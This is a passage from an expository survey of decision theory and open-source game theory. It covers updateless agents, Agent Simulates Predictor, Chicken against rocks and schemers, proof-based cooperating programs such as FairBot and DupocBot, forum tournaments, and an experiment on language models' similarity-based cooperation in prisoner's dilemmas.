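How often the models cooperated hardly depended on what the score measured. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, a personality test, questions about Newcomb-like problems and earlier rounds of the same game. Two of the sources were sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either model. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score was based on matching random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised these sequences as noise, but when the sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

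The researchers then measured real similarity between five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. One measure was the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. The other was each model's rating of how similar its partner was to itself, made after reading the partner's answers and explanations but without seeing its own answers. Nearly all the scores fell between 62% and 99%, except the share of identical answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, which was much lower. The models' ratings of one another depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the model it was judging.

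The models then played each other with these scores. Mutual defection gives each model a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, so the average payoffs show roughly how much they cooperated.

| Test behind the score | Average payoff, score from identical answers | Average payoff, score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
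| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows that the models' choices depend heavily on the measure. Tested on the same questions, the same models defected almost every time when given one score and mostly cooperated when given the other. None of these scores estimates *c* − *d* for the game the models were about to play. GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, would get 3 against any partner that cooperated because of a high score, and it would have many chances to do so in a mixed population of agents.

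The experiment shows that many current models will cooperate for selfish reasons when they believe their partner thinks as they do, and will accept poor evidence for this belief. Kundu and colleagues write that they are unlikely to settle whether ideal agents should reason this way, because a causal decision theorist who sees similarity as mere correlation would defect however similar the partner was. They also cite earlier evaluations in which more capable models favoured EDT more. This is some evidence about what future systems will do, but the human experts who have studied these problems most closely still disagree.

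Comparing payoffs doesn't settle the question either. An experimenter could replace a cooperating model's answer with "defect" just before scoring. Its partner's answer would stay the same, and the model would score 1 point more. A causal theorist would conclude that the model should have defected. An evidential theorist would reply that the replacement is only outside interference, and that a model that had defected by its own reasoning would probably have had a different partner.

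## What should an updateless agent do when it knows how its opponent decides?

A similarity score is weak evidence about what another agent will do. The other agent's source code is much better evidence, and an agent with enough computing power could run the code to find out. But in some games, updateless agents as Dai defined them end up worse off than an agent that can't do this calculation, because they ignore only what they observe, not what they work out by mathematics.

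### Agent Simulates Predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The boxes hold the usual sums. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so it reasons about the program in general terms, much as a person can tell that a chess program will take an undefended queen without tracing its code. The agent can run the predictor's whole program. It reasons like this:

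1. It runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
3. It takes both boxes in either case.

The predictor can follow this argument even though it can't follow the agent's simulation, so it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor can't take the argument's first step, so it treats the forecast as depending on its choice, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

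UDT 1.1 can still take both boxes here, even though it compares whole policies. It gets its probabilities from Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. If the subroutine is strong enough to run the predictor, it gives the same contents for the box under every policy, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better. In effect, the simulation makes the opaque box transparent. An updateless agent that sees a million dollars in a transparent box leaves the $1,000 behind, because it doesn't update on what it sees. But if it calculates that the million is there, the calculation changes the probabilities it uses to compare policies.

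The agent can avoid this problem by choosing a policy before it runs the simulation. It must compare four policies, assuming the predictor can work out which one the agent has chosen.

| Policy | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the simulation shows | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Take one box if the opaque box is full, both if it is empty | Either forecast comes true | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
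| Take both boxes if the opaque box is full, one if it is empty | Neither forecast comes true | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Only the policy of always taking one box guarantees the million. An agent that has adopted this policy can still run the simulation, as long as it doesn't act on the result.

However, the agent has to make this comparison using the beliefs it holds before it has thought much. In Demski's formal version, called policy selection, it gets a small, fixed amount of time to choose. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) points out that the best available theory of logical uncertainty guarantees almost nothing about how good these early beliefs are. An agent that hasn't yet worked out that the predictor can foresee its policy has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

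### When proofs replace simulation

More computing power doesn't always hurt. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two models in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, and the agent does well in one of them. One side uses Peano arithmetic and can search proofs of any length, while the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can only search up to some large maximum length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

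In the model where the agent does well, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC. The agent works like proof-based UDT and looks for a proof of the highest payoff first. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does:

- If Peano arithmetic proves it, it is true, because ZFC can vouch for Peano arithmetic.
- If it is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing the agent's run step by step, since the run is finite.

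The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It finds no proof that any other action pays more, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

The other model swaps the two systems. The predictor's run now has the known limit, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000, from taking both. The agent takes both in either case. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

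The agent that succeeds has proved a link between its act and the forecast, while the agent that fails has proved the forecast itself and so expects to find the same thing in the box whatever it does. A commenter on the post suggests that the failing agent may be right to take both boxes given what it knows, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, which leaves the agent without a proof that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box pays nothing without also proving that it pays a million.

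### Is the problem fair?

Chris Leong argues in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that the problem is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. Two agents might both take one box, but if the predictor can't follow one agent's calculation, it may leave that agent's box empty. That agent's payoff then depends on its algorithm as well as its choice.

The UDT agent takes both boxes, the predictor correctly forecasts this, and the agent gets the same payoff as anyone else who takes both boxes, so it isn't treated unfairly. It could have had the million by taking one box for a simple reason.

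In the discussion, Dai asks why anyone would define fairness to exclude a problem that looks solvable and captures something about real bargaining. Leong suspects that an agent that does well on such problems must do badly on others. Dai replies that an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then use whichever theory suits it, and that this combination would itself be a decision theory that does well on both kinds. The reply seems right in principle, but the weak predictor would also have to be able to follow how the agent sorts problems, which limits how clever the sorting can be.

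Another commenter had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT and couldn't fit this one into any of them. A third commenter suggests playing the problem many times, with each new predictor able to study all the earlier rounds. Such a predictor would learn the agent's policy from the record, whatever the agent's code looked like, so only the policy would affect the payoff. That makes the problem fair, but an agent that expects more rounds also has an ordinary reason to take one box, because doing so builds a good record.

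### Demanding nine dollars out of ten

Some opponents, unlike Newcomb's predictor, can gain from the agent's mistake. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because that gets it $1 and anything higher gets it nothing.

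Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent, though their own proof-based version of UDT resists some kinds of pressure. In one example, a researcher who has the agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent looks for the best outcome first and finds a proof that refusing costs it nothing, because the researcher's copy of its algorithm would also refuse. So it refuses, and the researcher never releases the virus.

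The researcher runs the agent's algorithm, so the agent can prove that the researcher's action depends on the agent's own output. The human who writes 9 instead relies on a general argument about good predictors. The agent can simulate the human to prove that the human writes 9, and the proof needn't involve what the agent writes. The agent then has no proof that holding out for $5 would have led the human to ask for less, even if that is true.

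*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* lowers the maximum from 10 to 3, leaving 1 and 2 as the serious options. If the other player predicts correctly with probability *p*, writing 2 is worth 2*p* and writing 1 is worth 1, so the human should write 2 whenever *p* is above one half. A machine that always writes 2 would act like the human against a good predictor, but unlike the human, it would also write 2 against a bad one. A commenter noted that the game is more like Chicken than a prisoner's dilemma.

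### Three opponents in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. (The "chicken rule" for proof-searching agents is a separate idea.) The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Agent goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither act is always best, because an agent does better by going straight if the other driver swerves and by swerving if the other driver goes straight.

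Suppose first that the opponent is a car with a rock on the accelerator. It will go straight whatever anyone thinks or does, so the agent gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. All the decision theories recommend swerving.

Suppose that the opponent is a responder, which predicts the agent's act and then does whatever is best for itself. It swerves if it predicts that the agent will go straight, getting 1 instead of 0, and goes straight if it predicts that the agent will swerve, getting 3 instead of 2. A policy of going straight is therefore worth 3 to the agent and a policy of swerving is worth 1, so an updateless agent goes straight. Demski describes UDT agents as able to bully opponents like this. They decide before the responder does in logical time, which is the order in which reasoners settle facts by computing and can differ from clock order. But a UDT agent loses this advantage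 if it calculates the responder's act before it has settled its own policy. If the responder expects the agent to do this, and to swerve on finding that the responder will go straight, then the responder can safely go straight.

The hardest opponent is a schemer, which starts out as a responder but foresees that the agent will swerve for a rock. It then jams its own steering so that it can only go straight, and from that point it behaves exactly like a rock.

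The agent may still have reason to treat the two differently, because a schemer goes straight only if the agent's policy is to yield, whereas a rock goes straight regardless. If the agent swerves for both, it gets 1 each time. If its policy is instead to swerve for rocks but go straight at schemers, even if that means a crash, it still gets 1 against a rock. A schemer that foresees this policy gains nothing by jamming its steering, so it remains a responder and swerves, and the agent gets 3.

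This works only if the agent can tell why a car's steering is stuck. Suppose it can't, and its opponent is a potential schemer with prior probability *s* and otherwise a rock. A policy of yielding to every jammed car is worth 1. Never yielding is worth 3 against a potential schemer, which then won't jam its steering, and 0 against a rock, so its expected value is 3*s*. Never yielding is better if *s* is above one third.

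The agent must use the value *s* had before it saw a jammed car. If potential schemers always foresee its policy, every jammed car it meets will be a rock, and it will crash into all of them. Like the agent that pays Omega after seeing heads, it accepts a sure loss because of what its policy achieves in other cases. If potential schemers sometimes predict wrongly, it will crash into some schemers too.

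### Can proof-based UDT be bullied?

Commenters on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* debate at length whether existing versions of UDT can resist a schemer. One thinks that nobody can exploit a UDT agent for thinking more. In this commenter's view, the agent swerves for a madman but crashes into someone who became a madman in order to exploit it. The commenter says that crashing into this "formerly smart madman" lets the agent "retroactively erase the situation".

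When another commenter says that nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general, the first one defines a version of proof-based UDT to show what they mean. It chooses the act *a* with the highest guaranteed utility, that is, the highest *u* for which

□(A() = *a* → utility ≥ *u*),

where □ again means "is provable". In Chicken, swerving always guarantees at least 1. Going straight guarantees 3 if the agent can prove that the opponent will then swerve, and otherwise it guarantees nothing. So the agent swerves unless it has such a proof. It goes straight at an opponent whose program tells it to swerve whenever the agent doesn't, and it swerves for a rock.

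The second commenter asks what a human should do against this agent if it has enough computing power to simulate them. The commenter would go straight, because the agent would then prove that they go straight, and it would swerve to get 1 instead of 0. The agent's definition doesn't make it crash into people who reason this way.

The first commenter admits that they would go straight too, but only because they trust the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms were inconsistent, the agent might "prove" that the human swerves, go straight and cause a crash. The agent can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so a human who assumes their consistency can predict the agent better than it can predict itself. The commenter then asks for a strategy that beats the agent without this assumption and also swerves when it plays against itself. The challenge is interesting, but the commenter has conceded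 the point for practical purposes, since nearly everyone trusts arithmetic.

According to the second commenter, the agent would need something like logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy from a state of ignorance about both logical facts and observations. Even if the agent proves that its opponent goes straight, perhaps it shouldn't treat this as fixed when it decides. The bullied agent does treat it as fixed, so it assumes that the opponent goes straight whether or not it swerves, and finds that swerving is worth 1 and going straight is worth 0.

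A logically updateless agent would also consider how the opponent would act under each of the agent's policies, including the policy of going straight even after proving that the opponent goes straight. A schemer that foresaw this policy would never have jammed its steering, so the proof would not exist. A rock goes straight under every policy, so the proof would still exist and the agent should swerve. To compare the two cases, the agent has to suppose that a theorem it has already proved is false. This is a logical counterfactual about the opponent's program, and it is no easier to define than one about the agent's own program. The first commenter was still not convinced that there are other proofs an agent must not trust.

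### Hidden defectors

In these games, the agent knows which procedure its opponent uses, but in a problem called 2TDT-1CDT it does not. There are three programs, two of which run timeless decision theory. A visitor designs the third, and the other two may read its code. A referee then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling them which opponent they have drawn. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner gets 0.

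Suppose the visitor submits a CDT program. Each timeless program that plays has an even chance of facing the other one, so cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1. The timeless program therefore cooperates, and the visitor's program gets 6 by defecting against it. If the visitor had submitted a timeless program, all three would have cooperated and the visitor's program would have got only 5.

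The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the agents use CDT and the rest use UDT, that everyone knows *e*, and that nobody can tell which agents are which. Random pairs play once, with the twins' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Assume that the UDT agents' choices are perfectly correlated with one another. A UDT agent that cooperates gets 2 from another UDT agent and 0 from a CDT agent, while a CDT agent gets 3 from a UDT agent and 1 from another CDT agent. The averages are:

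- UDT agents: 2(1 − *e*) + 0 × *e* = 2(1 − *e*)
- CDT agents: 3(1 − *e*) + 1 × *e* = 3 − 2*e*

CDT agents average exactly 1 more than UDT agents, whatever *e* is. If one agent in a hundred uses CDT, UDT agents average 1.98 and CDT agents average 2.98. The UDT agents still do best to cooperate as long as *e* is below one half, because if they all defected, everyone would get 1.

This result weakens one of the main arguments for UDT, that agents using other theories would want to switch to it. A CDT agent in this population would lose about 1 by switching. If agents with higher payoffs also have more offspring, the share of CDT agents grows until it reaches one half. At that point the UDT agents have nothing to gain from cooperating, and if they stop, everyone gets 1. A few UDT agents in a population of CDT agents have no matching advantage, because they defect like everyone else and also get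 1.

Defenders of UDT answer that the CDT agents benefit from being hidden. If the UDT agents could recognise them, they would cooperate only with one another and average 2 − *e*, while the CDT agents would get 1. This explains the CDT agents' advantage, but the UDT agents do worse without having made a mistake, since they know exactly how many defectors there are.

Another answer is that being behind doesn't matter. To a UDT agent, a hidden defector is a part of the environment that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Given that such defectors exist, cooperating gets the agent 2(1 − *e*) and defecting gets it 1, and the payoffs give it no reason to care that somebody else gets more. This is a good defence of the UDT agents' choice, but it doesn't give a CDT agent any reason to join them.

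CDT agents can exploit being a minority because they aren't bound by a policy that covers the majority as well. Some people think this advantage comes from being in a small group and has little to do with CDT, but a minority of UDT agents wouldn't have it. Suppose all the agents use UDT, and chance assigns 99% of them to blue rooms and 1% to red rooms. An updateless agent chooses its policy before it takes account of its room's colour. The average payoff is 1.99 if everyone follows a policy of defecting only in red rooms and 2 if everyone always cooperates, so the agents in red rooms cooperate too, rather than defecting together and relying on the majority to cooperate.

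It may also matter why the CDT agents are there. If a random mutation produced them, nothing the UDT agents do could have prevented it. But the visitor in the three-program game submits a CDT program to exploit the two timeless programs, which will cooperate anyway. If the timeless programs had a policy of defecting whenever the visitor submitted a CDT program, the visitor would get 1 instead of 6 and would do better to submit a timeless one. They would have to adopt this policy before taking the visitor's program as given.

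### Why there is no best player

In the comments on Demski's post, Slepnev suggests that there is no best player of games with several players, because which player is best depends on who else exists. In Chicken, for example, a supposedly ideal player might swerve for rocks and get 2 against others of its kind. A rock does better than these players in a world full of them, because it gets 3 from each, but worse in a world full of rocks, where it gets 0 and the ideal player gets 1. If the ideal player refused to swerve for rocks, the rock would lose its advantage in the first world, but the ideal player would get 0 in the second, where a player that always swerves gets 1.

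Another commenter argues more generally that many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and if different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which player you face. A further comment adds that when programs can inspect each other, for any strategy there is another that tries to defect against exactly that one.

Some strategies are still better than others despite this argument. A UDT agent with a prior over possible opponents can pick the policy with the highest expected utility, as in the case of the jammed cars. But its prior may not suit the opponents it meets, and those opponents may have chosen their own policies because of how they expected UDT agents to behave.

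Demski agrees that no strategy works against every opponent. No act is best in every environment either, but decision theory can still identify the best act given a single agent's uncertainty, and Demski thinks that game theory has no equally satisfying account. Nash equilibrium assumes that the players know which equilibrium they are in, and two updateless agents that each try to settle their policy first have even less chance to find out. A commenter replies that game theory needn't explain how players reason, since it applies equally to the side-blotched lizard, whose three mating strategies involve no reasoning. The commenter adds that game theory sets a limit on what any decision theory can achieve.

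The examples from Chicken depend on the players having conflicting goals. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* observes that if all the players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected utility. The post concludes that an agent can adopt UDT without assuming that the others use it. That is a little too strong, because an agent's part in the best joint plan may be worthless if the others don't play theirs. Even two UDT agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate if several plans are equally good and the agents choose different ones.

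## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate?

Predicting an opponent's choice can hurt a UDT agent in Chicken, but the same kind of knowledge can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code before it cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004. He used the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stayed the same. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes this as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs.

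In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, when the other player cooperates, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gets 3 instead of 2, because the switch doesn't change what the other player does. In the program game, a player who switches to a defecting program can lose the other program's cooperation. The other program's code stays the same, but it may act differently because it now reads different code.

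The simplest program that works this way is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read code does not rule out mutual defection. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium in which the players choose definite acts remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code.

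### Cooperating only with an identical text

No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. But it is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two copies defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a "poor citizen" for this reason.

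The players also have to agree beforehand on the code they will submit. Checking for identical code protects a program from impostors, but it doesn't make the players keep their agreement. In *The Darwin Game* (2020), a LessWrong contest that ran until one program had eliminated the rest, a group of entrants planned to submit a CloneBot that would recognise copies of itself. One member wrote that they had betrayed the group and submitted a MimicBot instead. EarlyBirdMimicBot won, according to the contest's concluding post.

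### Cooperating on a proof

FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with FairBot's rule. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) makes the same point about the rule of sharing with anyone who would share with you.

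Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) proved in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that two FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves B.
2. It then also proves that each FairBot's opponent cooperates, which follows from B in one step.
3. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, so B is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself by inspecting the two programs, so it proves "if B is provable, then B".
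5. By Löb's theorem, which says that a system able to prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence, B is provable.
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem made an agent take the smaller sum in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to the better outcome. The proof also avoids an endless series of programs reasoning about each other. FairBot can't be exploited as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs. Two FairBots still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

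FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a system slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic. An opponent such as FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search fails without the added assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

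Neither program is practical as it stands, because a search through all proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots can still reason about each other within this limit, and so cooperate, if *k* is large enough. Levine lists finding the required *k* for any particular proof system as an open problem.

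### Failed searches

The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when its proof search fails. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than DupocBot's. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. If it were provable that both defect, both would find the proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that both defect.

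Duclaux and colleagues used the same exchange to settle an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Their proof system treats the two acts symmetrically, so exchanging the acts' names turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, so the two must act differently when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

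Other pairings remain unsettled because a program may be unable to prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it defects against itself, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore defects, but no proof within that limit shows this.

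DupocBot could likewise defect against an opponent that is certain to cooperate with it, if that opponent cooperates only because its own search finds nothing. In the cases that Duclaux and colleagues couldn't settle, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be.

### Running the opponent

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If both programs simply do this, each run starts another and neither program ever acts. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain then copies that move, so both players' programs are certain to cooperate. With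 ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

A program that always defects gets 3 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 5%, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld's program is thus slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. But it can deal with programs that nobody can prove anything useful about, such as large neural networks, and it responds the same way to any two programs that act alike.

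With three players, it may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others, the simulations multiply faster than the outright acts can stop them. When ε is 10%, the process ends only one time in nine, according to a calculation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024).

Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw its own depth at random before it simulates anything. Each program then controls the random numbers its simulated programs receive, so that they run at shallower depths. A program at the shallowest depth acts without simulating anyone. The result resembles a repeated game in which each program responds to what the others did in earlier rounds.

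If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain nearly everything that program equilibrium allows in principle. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least what it could get when the others hold its payoff as low as they can. His proof relies on comparing the programs' texts, as CliqueBot does. With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues get any such payoffs strictly above that minimum by simulation alone, and the players can also coordinate their acts.

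Without shared randomness, agents can't reach some of these equilibria. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. Each gets 10 if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, unless both others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. The others can't punish pirate 1 by defecting too, because pirate 1 is first in line and still gets 14.

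Let *d* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three-quarters of the time. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects at depth *d* or deeper and otherwise behaves as agreed. Pirate 2's program can detect this only at depth *d* + 1 or deeper. An unpunished defection gains 4 pieces and a punishment costs only 1, so pirate 2's program must reach that depth at least three-quarters of the time to deter pirate 1. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth *d* + 1 or deeper, and to deter this, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth *d* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of *d*.

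With shared random numbers, the three programs are always at the same depth and detect a defection together, so cooperation can be stable. Cooper and colleagues prove that independent randomness is enough whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' acts. The two-player twins' game meets this condition, because an agent's own cooperation always lowers its payoff by 1 and its partner's always raises it by 2.

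### Which programs spread?

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the outcome of every pairing among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator, a constant defector and four that use simulation. They checked the results in the proof language Lean. Some results depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths, and for those they checked what each possible answer would imply. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

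The equilibria of this eight-program game fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third is an equilibrium in which the players choose their programs at random and both cooperate with probability 11/18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players submit it with probability at least 1/9.

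The researchers then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Every population ended in full cooperation, usually with DupocBot coexisting with the constant cooperator and the simulation-based TitForTatBot. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to the unsolved problem, 95.9% of populations still ended in full cooperation. This is good evidence that proof-based cooperation can spread once DupocBot is present, but the researchers chose the eight programs, and contest entrants may submit very different ones.

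### The forum tournaments

LessWrong ran such a contest in 2013. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs received each other's source code and played a single prisoner's dilemma against each opponent. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39 points.

Luck played a large part in these results. Three entries that always cooperated behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the random programs dropped to third, sixth and seventh place.

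The new leader cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated. Against every other program it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing. The second-place program defected against every opponent, although its author had meant it to mimic them and had expected far more mutual cooperation.

These results don't contradict the theorems. A program equilibrium guarantees only that a player can't gain by switching programs when the opponent has submitted the matching one, and few entrants submitted anything like FairBot. Many entries were very simple, and several entrants found it hard to write programs that analysed others. One commenter thought random programs would get "utterly destroyed" in a second contest, because they are easy to recognise and defect against. The prize also went to the highest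 score in a single run, which favours programs whose scores vary a lot.

In a 2014 contest, programs played a repeated game and could run one another but not read one another's code. The leading entries simulated each opponent to see whether it would punish defection, and mostly cooperated with those that would. This was an easier test than a one-shot game, because repetition gives even selfish players an ordinary reason to cooperate.

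More recent work uses language models to read the opponent's strategy. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, do this because no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. Glass had a language model judge nine strategies, written in ordinary English, for either sharing a sum with the other player or taking all of it. The highest-scoring strategy shared with exactly those that would share with it, and the strategies that always shared or always took came last. The payoffs favored cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. A language model can recognize similar strategies despite differences in wording that would defeat CliqueBot, but it may misread a strategy, whereas a valid proof of what a program will do can't be wrong.

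### Reading code is not acausal influence

When two programs cooperate because they have read each other's code, ordinary causation explains it, since each program receives the other's code and responds to it. A CDT agent that expects to face FairBot should submit a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate, because doing so causes FairBot to cooperate. The twins in sealed rooms receive nothing from each other, so this argument gives a causal theorist no reason to cooperate in their case.

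Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about an opponent's program can be too little to support cooperation. Their result applies when each player can always change how their program acts without changing what the other program learns. For example, a player might submit a program that cooperates in every test the opponent can run and defects in the real game. The equilibria in which each player submits a definite program then have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game, so in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. Sealed rooms are the extreme case, in which the programs learn nothing at all.

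But this theorem doesn't refute FDT. It defines equilibrium by changing one player's program while holding the other's fixed, and an FDT agent facing its exact twin would refuse to treat the twin's program as fixed. The theorem doesn't settle whether the twins have some other reason to cooperate.

These games give stronger support to choosing policies in advance. Once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. A CDT or EDT agent that was free to reconsider then would defect, just as it would take the extra $1,000 after seeing a full transparent box. An opponent that read this agent's code would find no proof that it cooperates, and would defect too. FairBot is a policy that assigns an act to every program it might face, and the player judges it by the results of the whole policy, so even an updateless CDT agent has reason to submit it.

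The proofs do provide a clear example of logical dependence between programs that aren't copies. If one FairBot's programmer had instead written a program that defected, the other FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would have defected too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two of these programs also cooperate with each other. This condition is closer to how proof-based UDT compares its options, but each program still needs the other's code, which strangers who hope to trade acausally don't have.

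### Grim trigger in stages of proof

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski explains FairBot's behaviour as a repeated-game strategy called grim trigger. Logicians can work out stage by stage what programs like FairBot do, counting a sentence as provable at a given stage if it was true at every earlier one. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every sentence counts as provable there and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, then defects at every later stage.

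The same method explains why CupodBot does so badly. At stage 0, the claim that the opponent defects counts as provable, so CupodBot starts by defecting. The table shows both programs with no limit on proof length, and lists the action of the first-named program first.

| Stage | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot and a constant defector | CupodBot and CupodBot | FairBot and CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
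| 0 | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect |
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Defect, defect | Defect, cooperate |
| 2 and later | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Defect, defect | Defect, cooperate |

The last row shows what the programs actually do. The programs play only once and no time passes between the stages, so the repeated game exists only in the logic. Oesterheld's simulating program can similarly be understood as playing tit-for-tat, since it cooperates at the bottom of the chain of simulations and then copies its opponent's last move.

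Demski concludes that even agents that reason by proof are in effect learning from what happened at earlier stages. This weakens the hope that updateless agents will cooperate without updating on anything, although Demski offers the comparison as an intuition rather than a proof.

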